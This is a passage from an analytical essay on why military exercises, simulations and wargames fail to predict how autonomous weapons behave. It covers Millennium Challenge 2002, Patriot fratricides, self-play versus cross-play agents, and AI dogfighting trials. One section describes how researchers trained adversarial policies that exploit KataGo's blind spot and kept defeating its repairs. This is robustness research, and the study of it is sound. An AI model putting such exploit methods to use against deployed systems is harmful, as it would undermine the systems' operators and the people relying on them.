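Much better records exist for Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise that combined 13,500 people, real forces at nine sites and 42 linked computer models. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to assess new concepts for fast, decisive operations. The scenario was set in 2007, and a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy side, Red. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) recounts that Van Riper struck first, using speedboats full of explosives and missiles launched from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft. He sank 19 American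 ships, including a carrier, in about ten minutes. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, then told the controllers to refloat them.

Van Riper set out his objections in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it (National Security Archive, 2024). He wrote that the controllers counted only four American ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because they worked backwards from the smallest fleet that Blue, the American side, needed to carry on. From 29 July they sent instructions directly to his staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars and absorb the strikes that followed, and later had to script the surrender of two islands because Blue didn't have enough force to take all four. Blue also fired 67 more missile-defence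 interceptors than it could have had.

Kernan defended the exercise at a press briefing that September, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said he refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons because real troops were waiting and he had transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a war, he would have waited for the chemical contamination to clear.

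He also argued that the sinking was partly an artefact of the modelling. Safety rules kept the real ships in training lanes near the coast, and the computers moved the simulated ships to match. This put the fleet within sight of the shore, when it would normally have fought from over the horizon. The controllers had also disabled some of its defences because the software running them, which came from a model of warfare on the open sea, started attacking simulated airliners and merchant ships in crowded waters.

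The final report from Kernan's command, which Zenko quotes, says that controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", although Kernan insisted that nobody had decided the outcome beforehand.

Kernan's account of the sinking and Van Riper's account of the scripting can both be true. Van Riper's own report describes a software fault that helped Red by preventing one type of Blue missile from shooting down air-launched weapons. When a retired naval officer removed every hit by those weapons, the losses fell by only one cruiser, but he couldn't correct for the fleet's position in the same way. The nineteen sinkings are therefore a poor forecast of a real fleet's losses, and the controllers' figure of four is a worse one. The invasion of Iraq the following March did not test either figure, because it included no comparable attack on American ships.

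The exercise did rather well as a method of discovery. B. B. Bell, the general commanding Blue, said that everyone had learned a great lesson from the disaster, and he later set up at least 20 red teams. Red's methods also exposed a bad opponent model. The controllers' intelligence cell assumed that if Blue destroyed Red's main communications, Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. But Van Riper had planned to send his most sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio. The cell dropped its assumption only after detailed briefings from Red.

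The controllers may have discarded another finding when they disabled the ships' defences. Kernan said the attacks on civilian traffic "wouldn't happen", but the Vincennes had shot down an airliner in similar waters 14 years earlier. The runs therefore deserved a closer look, although the software may have been too crude to take seriously.

### Automated systems in unrehearsed combinations

In May 1982, during the Falklands War, two British warships waited off Pebble Island to intercept Argentine aircraft. HMS Coventry carried Sea Dart missiles for distant targets, and HMS Broadsword carried quick-reacting Sea Wolf missiles for close ones. In trials before the war, Sea Wolf, which was meant to stop aircraft, had even hit a naval shell in flight. When four Skyhawk jets approached on 25 May, Broadsword's crew was confident enough in Sea Wolf that British fighters held off, according to *25th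 May 1982*, a history on a website about HMS Coventry.

The first two jets came in very low. Broadsword's Sea Wolf tracking system locked up, and the crew could not reset it before the bombs fell, according to the Fandom wiki page *HMS Coventry (D118)*. The usual explanation is that the jets flew so close together that the system could not select either as its target. One bomb bounced off the sea and up through Broadsword's flight deck. According to the Royal Navy (2021), Broadsword was about to shoot at the second pair when Coventry, manoeuvring to escape, crossed its line of fire. Bombs hit Coventry, which capsized, and 19 of its crew died, according to the official despatch in The Gazette.

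In a range test, the target shell flies alone on a predictable path, and no friendly ship crosses in front of the launcher. During the second attack, Sea Wolf was working properly, but Coventry, which had good reason to take evasive action, turned in front of the launcher and was left undefended. Either ship could have passed its own tests many times without revealing this problem.

Something similar may have happened elsewhere in the fleet that day, when Argentine aircraft fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at the group around the carriers HMS Hermes and HMS Invincible. According to *Atlantic Conveyor*, a reconstruction of the attack, Hermes and the frigate HMS Ambuscade launched chaff, clouds of metallised strips that give a false radar echo. A minister told Parliament that the missiles found no warship and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship at the edge of their search area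 (Hansard, 1983). The ship was carrying helicopters and equipment for a forward airstrip.

Nobody can be sure that chaff sent the missiles there. According to HMS Ambuscade's website, the ship's decoys "may have diverted the missile". If they did, a trial of whether chaff protects the ship that fires it would have counted the event as a success, without measuring where the missile went next. Britain couldn't blame ignorance of the Exocet either, since its own warships carried an earlier version.

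In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack on American and British ships off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff to protect itself. The nearby frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx, a radar-directed gun for stopping missiles, in automatic mode. The gun mistook the chaff for a target and fired, and several rounds struck the Missouri. The incident resembles the patrol-boat encounter in that each automatic response made sense on its own, but here both ships belonged to the same navy. The US Navy had the software, the chaff and the ships, and could have tested them all together. Two rival navies face far more combinations and can test far fewer of them.

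### Warnings that nobody acted on

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and about a week later another shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. Between them, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

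The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. Patriot had fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its 11 engagements were against its own side. (*Machine Failing* also counts the F-16 incident, which makes it three in 12.) One cause was the system that checks whether an aircraft is friendly by sending it a coded radio query. The board found that this system "performed very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

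*Machine Failing* offers an explanation. Raytheon, the manufacturer, developed Patriot's software in a fixed sequence from specification to design to testing, and soldiers gave most of their feedback near the end, when changing the design was slow and expensive. Government auditors had found that in earlier rounds of Patriot development, the Army went ahead with production despite major problems found in testing.

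A known fault had also led to deaths in the previous war. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer lost timing precision when it ran for long periods. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

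The board's report on 2003 criticized Patriot's design as unsuited to the war. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the report showed the system had performed as designed, which may be true but doesn't answer that criticism. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software, as they would have to in a heavy missile attack. In Iraq they faced nine missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

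Even a good exercise could easily have missed the shootdowns, because there were only two in those 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. If an exercise had reproduced the war exactly and included 1,000 friendly flights, the chance of seeing no shootdown would have been $(1-1/20{,}500)^{1000}$, or about 95%. Failed identifications happened much more often, so exercises could reveal them long before anyone died, and counting only shootdowns would have discarded most of the useful information from the exercises.

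In the F/A-18 case, several Patriot radars close together were following the same aircraft, and their pulses produced false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles. *Machine Failing* accepts that developers would have struggled to find this problem in advance. Testing for it would have required several batteries and real aircraft in the same place. In 2016 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still reported anomalies in how new Patriot software identified friendly aircraft. A year later the office was still asking the Army to test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft.

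### Successes

The Defense Science Board judged that eight of Patriot's nine engagements with Iraqi missiles had definitely succeeded and the ninth probably had, and none of the nine missiles caused damage. The system's designers had prepared it for such targets, which were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But nine successes in nine attempts rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence.

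The most famous endorsement of wargaming came from Nimitz, who said after the Second World War that officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks near its end. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, since Japan's long-range torpedoes badly surprised American crews in 1942. His claim is also about discovering what could happen in a war. Players who try a great many versions of a war will meet most of its events in some game, but they won't know beforehand which version they will get. The games probably made events easier to recognise and respond to. The kamikaze exception is also significant, because Japan adopted the tactic late in the war, after its ordinary air attacks had stopped working.

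Analysts have also reconstructed real battles by computer. On 26 February 1991, American armoured cavalry destroyed a large Iraqi tank force near a desert map line called 73 Easting, with very few losses. Researchers interviewed the soldiers, surveyed the ground and rebuilt the battle as a simulation in which a viewer could follow individual vehicles. This produced an unusually detailed record of a modern tank battle. Analysts later used simulations of the battle to ask what would have happened if, for example, the Iraqis had posted better lookouts.

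The reconstruction matched the battle because its makers worked from what had happened, so it is a useful historical record but not a successful prediction. Its answers about better lookouts may well be right, but they can't be checked against a real battle. Before the war, the makers would also have had to guess how well the Iraqis would fight, which they instead learned from the survey afterwards.

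### Why remembered failures cannot give a failure rate

It is tempting to count these cases and conclude that military tests usually mislead. But people remember and write about the cases that went badly, and a short calculation shows how much this can distort the count. Let *f* be the true share of exercises that mislead. Let *a* be the chance that a misleading exercise becomes a well-known case, and *b* the same chance for a sound one. The share of misleading exercises among the well-known cases is then

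$$\frac{fa}{fa+(1-f)b}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 exercises out of 1,000 mislead, and that historians write about half of those but only 2% of the rest. Their books would then describe 25 misleading exercises and 19 sound ones. A reader would find that 57% of the recorded exercises were misleading, although only 5% of all exercises were. To correct for this, the reader would need to know the rates at which historians write about misleading and sound exercises, and nobody does. The bias can also run the other way. Someone who collected only remarks like Nimitz's would conclude that wargames almost never miss anything.

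Some cases are missing because the exercise worked. If a red team finds a dangerous firing rule and the navy changes it, there is no accident to write about. Weapons that do badly in tests may never be used in war. Others pass their tests but are not used in combat, so nobody learns whether the tests were right.

It is also hard to say what counts as a failure. The Midway game was right that aircraft might sink Akagi and Kaga, but wrong about which aircraft. Millennium Challenge was either a warning that commanders suppressed or an artefact of simulated ships being in the wrong place, depending on which part is scored. Two in 11 of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft, but only two in 41,000 friendly flights ended in a shootdown. Neither rate predicts what would happen in a war with more enemy missiles and fewer friendly aircraft.

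A single case can still refute a claim that something cannot happen. The Jarrett's firing on the Missouri's chaff showed that two defensive systems from the same navy are not always safe together. Estimating a rate requires a complete count, and the Ault Report comes closest to providing one because it was meant to include both successful and unsuccessful shots over a fixed period. Evidence from before an accident is also valuable because hindsight cannot have coloured it. *Machine Failing* points out that government auditors finished their interviews about the limits of Aegis testing in March 1988, more than three months before the Vincennes fired.

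Even a complete count of past accidents would be a doubtful guide to how often autonomous weapons will fail. Most of the systems in these cases had human crews, who differ from one ship or battery to the next and don't all make the same mistake at once. Scharre warns that autonomous weapons of one type can share a flaw and so fail in large numbers at the same time. For example, a fleet of 100 identical autonomous boats might operate for ten years without an incident, until the enemy does something new and all 100 fail in one afternoon.

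## Experiments that match machines against machines

The encounter between the Jarrett's gun and the Missouri's chaff was accidental. Researchers have also deliberately matched separately built machines against each other in card and board games, hacking contests and simulated dogfights, and occasionally in the air. In the most useful of these experiments, someone else supplied the opponent, whereas in a navy's own tests the same organisation usually builds the weapon and writes the software for the simulated enemy.

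### Self-play and cross-play

Developers of game-playing programs mostly rely on self-play, in which a program improves by playing millions of games against copies of itself. Cross-play matches agents that were developed separately and have never played each other. A program that does very well in self-play can do very badly in cross-play.

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of hints to work together towards a perfect score of 25. Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and Foerster, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), trained one type of agent that averaged about 24 points when it played with a copy of itself. When they paired agents from separate runs of the same training program, the average fell below 3.

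Each run had settled on its own code for hints. In one run a hint about red might mean "play your newest card", and in another "throw it away". The difference did not show up in training because each agent had only played with partners that used its own code. The researchers then shuffled the colours at random during training so that agents could not build arbitrary habits on them, and the average cross-play score rose to about 15.

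A warning at sea also depends on a shared code. If Navy A trained its boat by self-play, both copies might learn that weapon-aiming radar means "turn away", and the boat could complete a million encounters without a shot being fired. But Navy B's boat, which never learned that code, charges at such a radar.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), from DeepMind, describes a set of tests for this weakness. Developers can train their agents in a simulated game for as long as they like, but the organisers withhold the other players that the agents will meet in the test. Some scenarios add one unfamiliar player to a group of trained agents, while others place a few trained agents in a group of unfamiliar players, who may be generous, selfish or quick to retaliate. The first release had about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that agents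 fitted too closely to the players they trained with can be "extremely brittle".

Navy A could likewise hold back some test opponents from its developers. If they can see every opponent, they will eventually tune the boat to beat them, and its test scores will be a poor guide to how it would do against anyone else. But DeepMind's researchers produced their held-back opponents with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the same general method that most of the tested agents use. Those opponents are therefore new to the agents but not very foreign to the agents' developers.

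### A weak player that beats a champion

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and played far better than any human. The researchers chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go players compete from the first move, so KataGo's training should already have exposed any weakness that was easy to find.

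Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one advantage was that it could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict KataGo's likely reply. The researchers trained it against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it learn only from its own side of each game, so it learned to beat KataGo in particular rather than to play Go well.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with look-ahead search switched off, by getting KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that blocked such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo with 4,096 steps of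 search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. More thinking time helps KataGo a little, but it still lost 36 of 50 games with ten million steps of search per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

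Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, which makes a cycle like the one among the three patrol boats. If the game is even, KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Ordinary testing had given no sign of this flaw. KataGo had beaten two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and enthusiasts and professionals had practiced with it since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

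The attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Playing on a public server without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. People have since used ring attacks against programs from several other developers, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five of them.

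An enemy that captured one of Navy A's boats in working order could train against it in the same way. One that had only watched the boat from a distance would start with a much lower chance of success, though a perceptive officer might improve it.

### Repairs that lasted until the next attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker against that version, and the retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games using a slightly different ring.

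Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later tested three kinds of defence. One was the extra training that KataGo's developers had continued to give it. Against the December 2023 version, a new ring attack won 65% of games, or 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as much, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary. The team also found an unrelated attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This attack won 91% of games at a modest search setting, and training it took 6% of the computing used to train KataGo. The developers added both attacks to KataGo's training positions. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even at the deeper search setting.

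For the second defence they ran an arms race of nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training an attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games against it at the deeper setting, with about a quarter of its computing. A separate attacker, which had never seen the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 steps of search with less than 5% of the computing.

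That second result looks less alarming when the defender searches more. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page from the project, gives the same attacker's win rate as 4% when the defender searches for 4,096 steps. The repeated training therefore did protect a defender that had time to search, but a boat with twenty seconds to decide may not have enough time.

The third defence replaced the type of neural network inside the program, but ring attacks beat the new network too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program explores little when its opponent is identical in strength and reasoning. Their result rules out one alternative explanation but does not show that self-play is responsible.

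KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the attacks on the nine-round version and the new network are both still ring attacks. This is mildly reassuring, since the researchers have not kept finding unrelated flaws. But so much training still failed to remove one known flaw that a beginner can learn to avoid in a few minutes, which is rather damning.

After each repair, a tester who only replayed the old attack would have reported a win rate near 100% and declared the problem solved. Training new attackers gave a more accurate test but took a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one called MADRID, which searches directly for situations that a program handles badly. It needs no training and works on any type of agent.

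### A swarm trained against one enemy

Militaries have also let a computer evolve both sides of a battle. In their thesis, *The American Way of Swarm*, US Air Force officers Schuety and Will (2018) trained 50 simulated drones to defend a base against 150 small ground units, such as mortar teams. These units approached from five directions and could hit the base from up to 1.5 miles away. The drones only searched, and friendly forces then removed any unit the drones found.

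Six numbers controlled the drones' behaviour, including how often a drone wandered at random and how far from the base it searched. Another six controlled the enemy, including how often it fired and whether it massed its forces. The program tried 100 combinations for each side, kept the best ten, and filled the next generation with variations on those and new random combinations. It played 780,000 games over two days.

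To measure progress, the officers played the swarm against a fixed baseline enemy that they had evolved earlier in the same game. Average damage to the base started at just over 120% (each hit adds 1%, so the total can pass 100%) and fell to 70% after one generation and 41% after thirty. The officers call this a reduction of 78–82%, which must mean percentage points, since going from 120 to 41 is a cut of about two-thirds.

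The officers evolved the baseline enemy again from a different starting population and got nearly the same result, so the program was probably finding the best attack available within the game. But the game allowed only attacks that six numbers could describe. The enemy couldn't shoot down drones, jam their radios or hide among civilians, and messages between drones always got through.

The trained swarm had also adapted to the enemy's assumed range. It searched out to about the enemy's maximum firing distance, because a wider search would have spread the drones too thinly. A real enemy whose weapon reached three miles instead of 1.5 could fire from ground that the swarm had learned not to search, and the area to search would be four times as large.

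Schuety and Will recognize this problem, warning that the swarm will not perform as expected if designers underestimate the enemy's speed or range. They suggest changing one assumption, letting the enemy evolve again, and playing that enemy against the original swarm. This is a good test, and fast at 10 milliseconds a game, but it can only reveal the effects of wrong assumptions that someone thinks to change.

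### Machines that hack each other

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven independent teams each entered a program that had to compete against the others without human help. Every program received copies of the same unfamiliar software and had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and prove that it could break into its rivals' copies.

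The score for each piece of software multiplied three things: how well the program kept it running, whether rivals had broken in, and how many rivals the program had broken into. A successful break-in halved the score. A repair also lowered the score, because it took the software offline for a round and could slow it down afterwards. If a repair lowered the score by 5%, it was worth making only if the chance of a break-in was above 10%. That chance depended on how good the rivals were, which no team could learn by running its program against itself.

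Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize even though it stopped working properly partway through. Its early lead was large enough, and leaving software alone at least avoided losing points for repairs. Mayhem then entered the human hacking contest at DEF CON that week and finished last of 15 teams, so its win over six other machines was a poor guide to how it would do against people.

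DARPA's more recent AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025. The finalists' programs found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. These programs are far more capable than those in the 2016 contest, but they did not attack one another. The challenge measured how well each program found and fixed flaws, so it provided no new evidence about how opposing programs respond to each other.

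### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

In August 2020, DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials matched agents from eight teams in simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The agents first fought opponents from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and then one another. An agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's in the final. It then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot.

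The simulator made the agents look more capable than they were in at least two ways. It gave each agent its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor does. Heron's agent also often flew straight at its opponent and fired head-on, which endangered no one in the simulator but which pilots avoid in training because they might collide.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the physical world. DARPA began to measure it for dogfighting agents in early December 2022, when developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew the aircraft several times over several days. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

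Small differences between simulation and flight matter at these speeds. In later tests, the X-62A and a human-flown F-16 passed nose to nose at 1,200 miles an hour, or about 540 metres a second. If information about the opponent arrives a fifth of a second late, an agent trained in a simulator without that delay would misplace the opponent by more than 100 metres.

The engineers narrowed the gap between simulation and flight by repeatedly training an agent in simulation, flying it, comparing the flight with the simulator's forecast and changing the software. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could put a new agent in the air within hours because a safety system on the aircraft would step in if the agent misbehaved. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines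 of flight-critical software. These figures indicate how much work the transfer took, but they don't measure how wide the gap was at the start or the end.

By September 2023 the X-62A was dogfighting a human-flown F-16, less than a year after engineers first installed the agents, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Officials declined to say how often it won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The flights are good evidence for that claim, but there is no public win rate to compare with Heron's five wins to none.

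In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes rule out only failure rates above about 10.5%, and only for targets that behave like that T-38.

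Development has since moved beyond a single experimental aircraft. By July 2026, an AI agent was flying a converted standard F-16, and DARPA (2026) plans to use these jets to test several agents in the air. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the outgoing programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in real warfare. In Sweden, Saab has flown its own agents in a Gripen E fighter after millions of hours of simulated flight, according to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (November 2026).

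Uncrewed fighters are following quickly. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reported the first flight test of Anduril's YFQ-44A in October 2025. In July 2026, a drone from the same US Air Force programme fired a real air-to-air missile (Udinmwen, 2026, *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*). On 26 October 2026 (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*), two of Anduril's aircraft flew on the same side in manoeuvres over Nevada. They ran software from Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021, and practised tactics for fighting enemies beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

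AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA's next goal is combat at longer distances, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The longer distances will probably make the opponent model more important. In a close dogfight, the enemy's choices are narrowed by how hard a fighter can turn. At 50 miles the enemy can jam, launch decoys, hold its fire or withdraw, and a better model of the aircraft won't predict which it will do.

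### Rival swarms and colliding boats

Cheap autonomous drones have fought each other in live flight at least once. In April 2017 DARPA invited the US military, naval and air force academies to Camp Roberts in California for its Service Academies Swarm Challenge. Each team flew up to 25 small drones in a half-hour battle. Teams scored points for hits with simulated weapons and for landing drones on the other side's ground. The Naval Academy won.

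The cadets and midshipmen had written their tactics separately, so the experiment was cross-play with real wind and radio trouble. But DARPA had given all three teams the same types of aircraft and much of the same basic software, so no team could be surprised by a drone faster than its own or by an unfamiliar sensor. Three teams also make only three pairings, far too few to estimate how often any given outcome occurs.

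Machines from rival builders can also interact in unexpected ways when they aren't competing. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats from two American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, off California. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and, while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate Navy test a few weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat ended up in the sea after the drone boat it was towing suddenly accelerated. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) suggests that the July crash was the first prominent accidental collision between two drone vessels.

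The boats were in the same trial, with officials watching, and neither was trying to defeat the other, so the crash is not evidence of how often hostile boats would fight. But the obstacle was very simple, a boat that had stopped, and the crash suggests that the first live meetings between separately built systems will reveal basic faults. Two navies that first meet in a crisis will not have had the chance to find those faults.

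### Friendly rivals and secret ones

Cross-play exposes a program to behavior that its own developers did not create, so it can reveal failures that self-play can't produce however long it runs. But contests have few entrants, and repeated runs against the same opponents add little, as with Navy A's ten guesses at Navy B's software. An agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials had seven rivals. If Navy A's boat faced seven such rivals and never wrongly opened fire, the same formula would only put an upper limit of about 35% on the share of similar opponents that would cause it to do so.

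Contest entrants are also unusually alike. They follow the same rules, often use the same simulator or aircraft, and draw on the same published research. The Go programs shared a blind spot even though they came from different developers in different countries, so matches between them were unlikely to reveal it. Navy B, by contrast, may have different sensors, orders and ideas of what counts as a threat.

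Navy B's aims may also differ from those of contest entrants, who show their best tactics because they want to win in public. Navy B has good reason to save its best tactics for a war. The swarm challenge, the dogfight trials and the Cyber Grand Challenge also all rewarded beating the other side, and none gave points for both sides withdrawing unharmed.

Navy A could change the scoring. It could ask outside teams to build their own versions of Navy B's boat from whatever intelligence exists, hide some of the entries from its own developers, and offer a prize to any team that gets Navy A's boat to fire at a vessel that posed no threat. It could also train an automated attacker for the same purpose, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. That would require a copy of Navy A's own software but no knowledge of Navy B's. If the attacker succeeded, Navy A would have found a dangerous fault in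 its boat, but it would still not know whether Navy B's boat ever behaves in a way that triggers it. If the attacker failed, Navy A's boat could still have a fault, as KataGo's flaw went unnoticed through about three years of public use.

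## Wargames played by people and by language models

Navy B's actions in a crisis depend on its officers as well as its software. The officers approve the boat's rules and decide when to send it out and what to do after a shooting. Wargames let people play those officers. Researchers have recently also had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these roles. The models can play far more games than people have time for.

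### Evidence that role-play can forecast

In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a test of whether role-play can predict how real conflicts end. He disguised six conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, and listed several possible outcomes for each. Some people read a description and picked the outcome they thought most likely. Game theorists made the same choice using the methods of their field. Other people played the parties and argued with each other, and Green treated their decision as their forecast.

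The role-players were right nearly two-thirds of the time, and the game theorists a little over a third of the time. People using unaided judgement were right less than 30% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. Role-play probably helps because each move in a conflict depends on the one before. A role-player only has to react to what the other side has just done, rather than imagine the whole sequence as someone reading alone must.

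This is encouraging for wargames, but it rests on six conflicts. If ten groups all predict the outcome of the nurses' dispute correctly, they have tested the method on only one dispute, just as Navy A's 300 runs of one version of the enemy's software tested only that version. The correct outcome was also always on the list, which can't be guaranteed in a war. And Green's players were people playing the roles of other people. A group playing Navy B's admirals might correctly forecast that the admirals would want a boat that is hard to intimidate, but it would have no special insight into what the resulting code does when a radar warning and a large wave arrive together.

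### People in command of imaginary machines

A tabletop wargame contains no weapon software, so people determine each machine's actions by consulting a rule or making a ruling. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a game about a crisis in East Asia in which players could choose how much freedom to give their autonomous forces. Players increased autonomy to signal resolve. At one point, machines acting on their own used force that the players did not want, in a situation they had not anticipated. RAND's researchers concluded that machine speed had contributed to unintended escalation.

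This was one game, and no real software was running, so the machines escalated only because somebody judged that they would. The players' use of the autonomy setting is more informative, because nobody had told them to use it as a signal. If real admirals do the same, rival boats that meet in a crisis will most likely both be in their least restrained mode, which may not be the mode their owners tested most.

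RAND also ran a tactical game, described in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020). The researchers adapted a commercial tabletop game in which a company-sized American force fights a Russian one. They wrote rules for remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, including how vulnerable each was to jamming, and had people play one game without the new technology and one with it.

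The remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that the enemy could easily exploit, partly because the rules made them vulnerable. Some of the Russian side's behaviour was also an artefact of the game's design. It could stay still because the game gave the players relatively little reconnaissance and artillery. But the rules did not require players to use robotic vehicles as bait, and they often did. This matters for Navy A because an enemy who treats its boat as bait may send it on approaches that no captain with a crew aboard would attempt.

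The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran experimental games in which some groups learned that an enemy had shot down their drone and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less severely. Two navies might therefore find it easier to back down after losing uncrewed boats than after losing sailors. But the games can't show how often a shootdown would happen, because Lin-Greenberg put one in the scenario.

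In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) also scripted the machine's failure. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, each playing advisers to a US president in 2026. In the scenario, a US carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and the advisers must set the rules for using a new autonomous weapon. The researchers randomly varied what they told each team about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations.

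In the second half, every team heard that the president had used the weapon, whatever they had advised, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The teams then planned a response to a China that was either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo, and this difference did affect their choices. The script required the misfire in all 48 games, so the evidence is about the advisers rather than the weapon. It is slightly worrying that they didn't noticeably change their advice when the weapon was less accurate.

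*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, comes closest to reproducing the two navies' ignorance of each other. In 2023 the centre gathered 29 players, each with at least ten years' national security experience, to run a country called Green State in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple State had built artificial intelligence into its forces, and the other was told that the extent was unknown. Everything else was the same, including Purple State's moves, which the organisers had fixed in advance so that the crisis worsened in each of three rounds.

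At first, players who did not know about the rival's AI applied about the same total pressure as players who did, and the two groups gave similar ratings to the risk of nuclear war. Their early moves differed, though. Players who knew chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, compared with four in the other group, and some expected the rival's software to notice small gestures. Players who did not know made more medium-strength moves to test how Purple State would react. By the third round, after large conventional attacks, they also hit back significantly harder, arguing that this was the best way to stop the war from growing.

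If that result holds up, the secrecy that prevents rivals from testing together also makes their officers more aggressive once fighting starts. But CSIS reported six comparisons between the groups, and only this one was statistically significant. If the groups did not differ, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time ($1-0.95^6$).

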